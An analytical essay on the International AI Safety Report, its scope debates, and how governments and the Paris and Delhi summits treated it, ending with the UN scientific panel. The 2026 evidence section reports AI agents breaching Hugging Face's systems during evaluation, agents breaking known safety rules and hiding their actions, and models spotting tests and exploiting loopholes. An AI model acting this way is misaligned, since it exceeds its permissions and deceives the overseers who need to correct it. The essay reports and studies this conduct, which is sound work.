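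The second report, published in 2026, focused instead on emerging risks. Bengio and colleagues justified this by citing the Bletchley summit's emphasis on dangers at the frontier of AI and arguing that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it oddly leaves the report without a section on biased outputs or privacy violations, which the first full report had listed among the well-established harms. The second report does have a section on loss of control, which existing systems lack the capabilities to cause.

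The narrower report still covers problems that concern people now as well as hypothetical catastrophes. These include scams, fake intimate images, unreliable advice and job losses. It also has a new section on human autonomy, which discusses AI companions and people's tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. This meets a small part of what Seoighe wanted, but human rights still have no section of their own.

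### Evidence from 2026

The second report came with a claim that experts were converging on its core findings, although they still disagreed on some questions. The text supports this claim on the direction of progress. In May 2024 some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, whereas in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts expected AI to keep improving. They also reported that models now more often recognised tests and found loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The summary no longer lists the three opinions on how likely loss of control is, but it gives no agreed estimate either, so experts may still disagree about the outcome even if they agree that the warning signs are growing.

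On 21 September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long warned about three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it has a goal that conflicts with what people intend, it is able to act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel found that current training methods can leave agents with goals nobody gave them, and that such agents may break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not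 treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

Bengio co-chairs the panel, so the brief is not an independent check on his reports. The brief also defines loss of control more broadly, to include any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition in the first full report also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. People stopped the 2026 incident, so it would not meet the older definition.

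Even so, the incident weakens the argument of some researchers, described in the interim report, that there has been little progress towards the kinds of AI that could pose this risk. It has less bearing on Seoighe's objection, which was about discouraging readers from acting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took care to give readers some encouragement. Qinghua Lu, one of its members, pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems, but warned that their methods might not be enough for more capable agents.

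The brief supports Dobbe in one respect. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, which is a failure outside the model, and Lu called for "system-level assurance" covering both the AI and the system around it. But if an AI model, unlike a pilot's weather model, may adopt its own goals, hide its errors and learn to plan around safeguards, engineers have to study the model as well. The reports' close attention to model behaviour therefore looks better justified than it did in February 2025.

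The dispute over likelihood is no closer to being resolved, because no one can tell from one halted incident how often others will occur or how much harm they could do. The complaint about scope also stands, because the UN panel chose loss of control for its first thematic brief, even though its preliminary report was broader. Bengio's team had covered that subject in every edition.

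## How governments and companies responded, and the Paris summit

Governments welcomed the International AI Safety Report early and warmly, but most discussion of its findings took place at side events and specialist sessions. There is much less evidence that the report changed any policy.

### Official welcomes

The interim report came out on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, predicted that Bengio's work would play a substantial role in the discussions there. The UK government's press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, also carried praise from 13 experts and officials. Ziv Katzir, who ran Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure, called the report perhaps the most "methodical, comprehensive, balanced, and nuanced" attempt so far to map what will influence AI's development. Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist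 of Australia's national research agency, found it "brave and insightful" and hoped later editions would include more of the experience of First Nations peoples.

Several of the experts who praised the report had helped to produce it. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who called it timely and authoritative, was among the contributors Bengio listed in the interim report. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was pleased that the writers had adopted the major suggestions he made as a member of the advisory panel. He was also the most restrained of the 13, describing the report as a good starting point that could not prevent every risk. Public support for one text from experts from China, Israel and Australia was useful, but it was not evidence of what their governments would do with the report.

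The UK government made larger promises when it welcomed the first full report. It predicted in a press release of 29 January 2025, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, that the report would become "the global handbook on AI safety". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, talked first about economic growth and public services, then added that safety had to be "baked in from the outset". The same day, Kyle (2025) sent the report to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, and promised copies for the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. His letter begins with the government's plan to speed up growth through AI. The letter describes the report as a future resource for policymakers but does not name any policy that the findings might affect.

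Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital technologies, praised Bengio's team and wanted its work to continue in the long term. She called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust" and said that scientific research had to remain fundamental to work on it. Her government was about to host the Paris summit, where leaders were supposed to discuss the team's work.

### What AI companies said

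AI companies said little about the report in public and contributed mainly by reviewing drafts in private. The British trade association techUK did publish a summary of the interim report, *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*. It repeated the doubts raised in the report about existing safety methods and invited member companies to send their views.

On 11 February 2025, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, joined a public discussion straight after Bengio had presented the first full report at a Paris conference run by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique and co-organised by Microsoft. According to the think tank's summary, *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (2025), Crampton called for an international scientific approach to testing. She said she could count on one or two hands the companies well established in testing AI for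 others, and suggested learning from older industries such as aviation. Her remarks are compatible with the report, but the summary does not record her opinion of its findings.

Companies did take some action on safety around this time. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford welcomed new voluntary commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, in the form of documents explaining how each company would manage the risks of its most capable models. He noted that the French company Mistral had promised such a document but not delivered it. Twelve companies published or updated one during 2025. The first full report probably deserves little of the credit, since companies had promised these documents in Seoul eight months before it came out.

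### Why France wanted a different summit

The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", but France named its own the "AI Action Summit". Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, explained the change in an interview quoted by Tech Policy Press, saying that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks". Shortly before the summit, she told reporters that France did not want to spend its time talking only about risks when there were also real opportunities, The News International reported.

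Attracting investment was a large part of France's plan for the summit. Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes how Macron used the event to present France as Europe's leader in AI. France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with the 100 people from 30 countries to which Britain had limited the Bletchley summit. The larger attendance made agreement harder but helped to attract money, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

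According to Giulia Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, the programme had five themes: trust, global governance, jobs, culture and innovation, and AI that serves the public. There was a reasonable case for this breadth, since many countries care more about jobs and access to AI than about the most advanced models, and Ireland's nominee had complained that the interim report was too narrow. Even Wildeford, one of the summit's harshest critics, thought the French investment was good news.

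But the agenda left out the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. Bouverot defended this before the summit by saying that there was no evidence of that risk today. The first full International AI Safety Report largely supported her view of existing systems, but it also recorded serious disagreement among experts about the years ahead, the part of the question that a summit on future policy could most usefully have discussed.

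### Where the report appeared in Paris

Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure, a leading French university, on 6 February, as scientists opened the week of events around the summit. His remarks went well beyond its text. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, a story from the news agency AFP, quotes him calling for heavier international regulation and saying that what scared him most was that humanity could disappear within ten years. A caption beside the story wrongly credits the report with pushing for tighter regulation. The mistake is easy to make because Bengio chairs the report, which is neutral, and is also a prominent campaigner.

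At the conference on 11 February, Bengio was more careful to separate the two roles. He told the audience that the report was not political and set no priorities. He then gave his own view that companies invested too little in safety because they were competing on capabilities, and that legal liability might change this. Denise Wong, co-director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, called the report a first step towards a global consensus. Audrey Plonk said that the OECD would keep contributing to future editions. The speakers agreed that the most pressing problem was the lack of scientific consensus on AI's risks and how to measure them.

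Bengio also shared a stage with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, at a forum held by the Tony Blair Institute. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" report and said that the Chinese translation came to around 400 pages and that she had not finished it. Two weeks later, Fu (2025) wrote in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that the report had "received much attention in China". She found one statement in it particularly thought-provoking, that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes.

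The two remarks do not conflict. Fu recalls making both on the same panel, so the BBC's story left out the compliment. Her joke also had a practical point, because few ministers will read a document that long. The UK government added the executive summary in Chinese, French and three other languages to its web page on 18 February, a week after the summit ended.

The panel took place outside the main summit programme, and sources disagree about its date. The BBC places it before the two-day summit began on Monday 10 February, while Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an account from Fu's research centre, dates it to the 10th. Both describe a substantive argument about open-source AI, meaning models that developers release for anyone to inspect and modify. Fu, a former Chinese official, argued that openness helps people find and fix safety problems. Bengio,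 the report's chair, replied that it also helps criminals, though he conceded that faults were easier to spot in the Chinese model DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

The mood was different in the Grand Palais, where the leaders met. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes Bouverot's opening remark that it was "high time" to move from science fiction to real-world applications of AI. Google's head, Sundar Pichai, told delegates that the biggest risk could be missing out, according to Axios's *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Stanford HAI, a university research institute, quotes a speech in which US vice president JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

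Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room", and that groups wanting to talk about security threats or company safety frameworks had to hire hotel rooms around the city at short notice. He admitted that he and many colleagues had expected France to respect the process begun at Bletchley and had misjudged how fast political priorities were changing.

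Wildeford called the report "well done" and said France was "dangerously wrong to dismiss it". He wrote that the summit had pushed it into one of many side events and "ignored it completely". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet similarly wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that France had "sidelined" the report's scientists. They described banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

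These writers all wanted the summit to focus on safety, so their disappointment is unsurprising. Caroli's account is more measured and largely supports theirs. She found Bengio "omnipresent" at the roughly 100 side events, while the leaders played down safety in their speeches. The British government's later statement that the report "was presented at the AI Action Summit" is therefore true only if the side events count. Wildeford's word "completely" is too strong for the week as a whole, but it accurately describes the document the leaders signed.

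That document, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, never mentions the report, although the report was already finished and many of the signatory governments had helped to guide it. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada names science as one of three principles behind the summit's actions. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel, which did not yet exist.

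### The American and British refusals

The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement. A British spokesperson said that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American reasons are less certain. Caroli reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a newspaper report that the US had insisted on removing any mention of existential risk, environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentions environmental impact and the UN but not existential risk, so the dispute over existential risk cannot explain why the US rejected it.

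The statement did not mention the International AI Safety Report, so neither country's refusal to sign was a judgment on it. Britain had paid for the report's secretariat and published the report less than two weeks earlier, and its complaint about national security was closer to the report's concerns than the statement was. Wildeford praised the report and was glad that both countries had refused to sign. The wider damage was to the summits. Some European officials told Caroli's think tank that they were considering asking for no more summits and would rather concentrate on existing commitments such as the planned UN panel.

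### The United States and the second report

A year later, the United States declined to support the final version of the second report, though American officials had commented on earlier drafts. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reports that 29 nations, still including China and Britain, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD.

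Nobody has established whether the US government objected to the content or to international commitments in general. The Department of Commerce, whose lawyer had sat on the earlier panel, did not respond to a request for comment. The second explanation is plausible because the United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. Bengio commented mildly that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

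The loss of US backing probably had little effect on the text. American experts still worked on it, including the senior advisers Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Lee Tiedrich of the University of Maryland. The political effect was greater, because the country with most of the leading AI companies no longer endorsed the findings and its officials could ignore them more easily.

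On 12 February, nine days after the second report appeared, the United States also voted against appointing the members of the UN's new scientific panel. Its representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN record of the meeting. Only Paraguay joined the US in voting no, while 117 countries voted in favour. The US objection concerned sovereignty and the proper role of the UN, so it does not automatically apply to Bengio's report, which is not a UN project.

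### Delhi

Bengio told Transformer before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that he did not expect treaties but hoped for informal coordination between countries. A year earlier, Wildeford had predicted that India would, by default, repeat what he saw as France's mistakes. The summit's declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, partly supports his prediction.

| | Paris statement, 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, 2026 |
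|---|---|---|
| Countries and organisations endorsing it | 60 | 92 |
| United States and Britain | Neither signed | Both endorsed it |
| International AI Safety Report | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| UN scientific panel | Commitment reaffirmed | Not mentioned |
| AI safety | Praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits | The word "safety" does not appear |

The declaration refers instead to the "potential security aspects" of AI and to voluntary measures led by industry. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, thought US support showed how weak the declaration was. She called the agenda "AI-industry approved" in an AFP story carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). Her inference is hard to test, but the two summits suggest that a declaration that places few demands on governments can win US support, even though the US had just withdrawn its support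 from a report that made no recommendations.

The report got a more serious hearing in a session on 20 February, which Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) transcribed. Bengio, Nelson and Tiedrich took part, as did Adam Beaumont, director of the British institute that hosts the secretariat. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, came closest to being an outsider.

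Bengio said the biggest change since 2025 was AI agents, which can work for hours or days with access to passwords and the internet and with much less human oversight than a chatbot. Teo accepted the need for rules but wanted careful ones, because badly aimed requirements could slow innovation and give citizens a false promise of protection. She compared AI to IKEA furniture, saying that customers rely on the company to have tested a sofa and should not have to test it themselves. She said policymakers therefore need to decide where testing should be compulsory.

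Teo also gave a warning relevant to the report's focus. She said ministers in Southeast Asia were most upset about harmful AI-generated images because their constituents were. If experts neglected such immediate problems, the discussion might "feel too theoretical" and governments might lose interest before they had learned to cooperate. The year before, Singapore had passed a law requiring online services to remove harmful images once someone notifies them. Teo cited it as an example of acting on a known harm and did not attribute it to the report.

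Nelson hoped that the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines". Bengio thought something was missing between the evidence and politicians' decisions. He proposed that scientists work with economists and other social scientists to set out policy options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each, without recommending any.

Listing options would make the report easier to use and its influence easier to trace, since a government could say which option it had chosen. It would also test the arrangement that has kept so many governments involved, because someone would have to decide which options are reasonable enough to list, and a government that dislikes an option may see its inclusion as advice. The Bletchley mandate ruled out recommendations, and Bengio called that a great starting point.

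So far the report's clearest uses have been in research and further assessment. The Singapore Consensus, an agreed list of priorities for safety research, quoted the report's passage on loss of control. Neither the official statements welcoming the report nor the texts from Paris and Delhi attribute a law or regulation to it. Officials may well have drawn on it without saying so, as they do with much scientific advice.

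### The UN panel and a third edition

The UN General Assembly voted to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years, and its chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. At the meeting that appointed them, Britain urged the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. Bengio's report had done this from the start. China wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue, which has never been a main purpose of Bengio's report.

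The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It covers seven areas, including health, agriculture, human rights and child safety, and considers opportunities as well as risks. It is much closer in scope to the broad UN assessment that the Carnegie and Oxford Martin paper had proposed than to the second International AI Safety Report.

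The UN panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on, nearly the same idea as the evidence dilemma that Bengio's report had described 18 months earlier. Bengio helped to lead both projects, so the overlap does not show that UN experts reached the idea independently. Still, an argument absent from the Paris statement now appears in the UN's own work.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also has a political meeting designed around its findings, which the International AI Safety Report lacked in Paris. The panel released its preliminary report days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, so that governments would have a common scientific starting point. At the launch, Ressa warned that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", Xinhua reported. In September, the panel timed its brief on loss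 of control for the week when world leaders gathered in New York. That same week, Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents from leading companies had recently done things that would be crimes if a person had done them (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in May 2027. Plans for a third International AI Safety Report are less definite. The British government has said future reports will appear on the project's website, and Bengio said in Delhi that he was committed to supporting such work.
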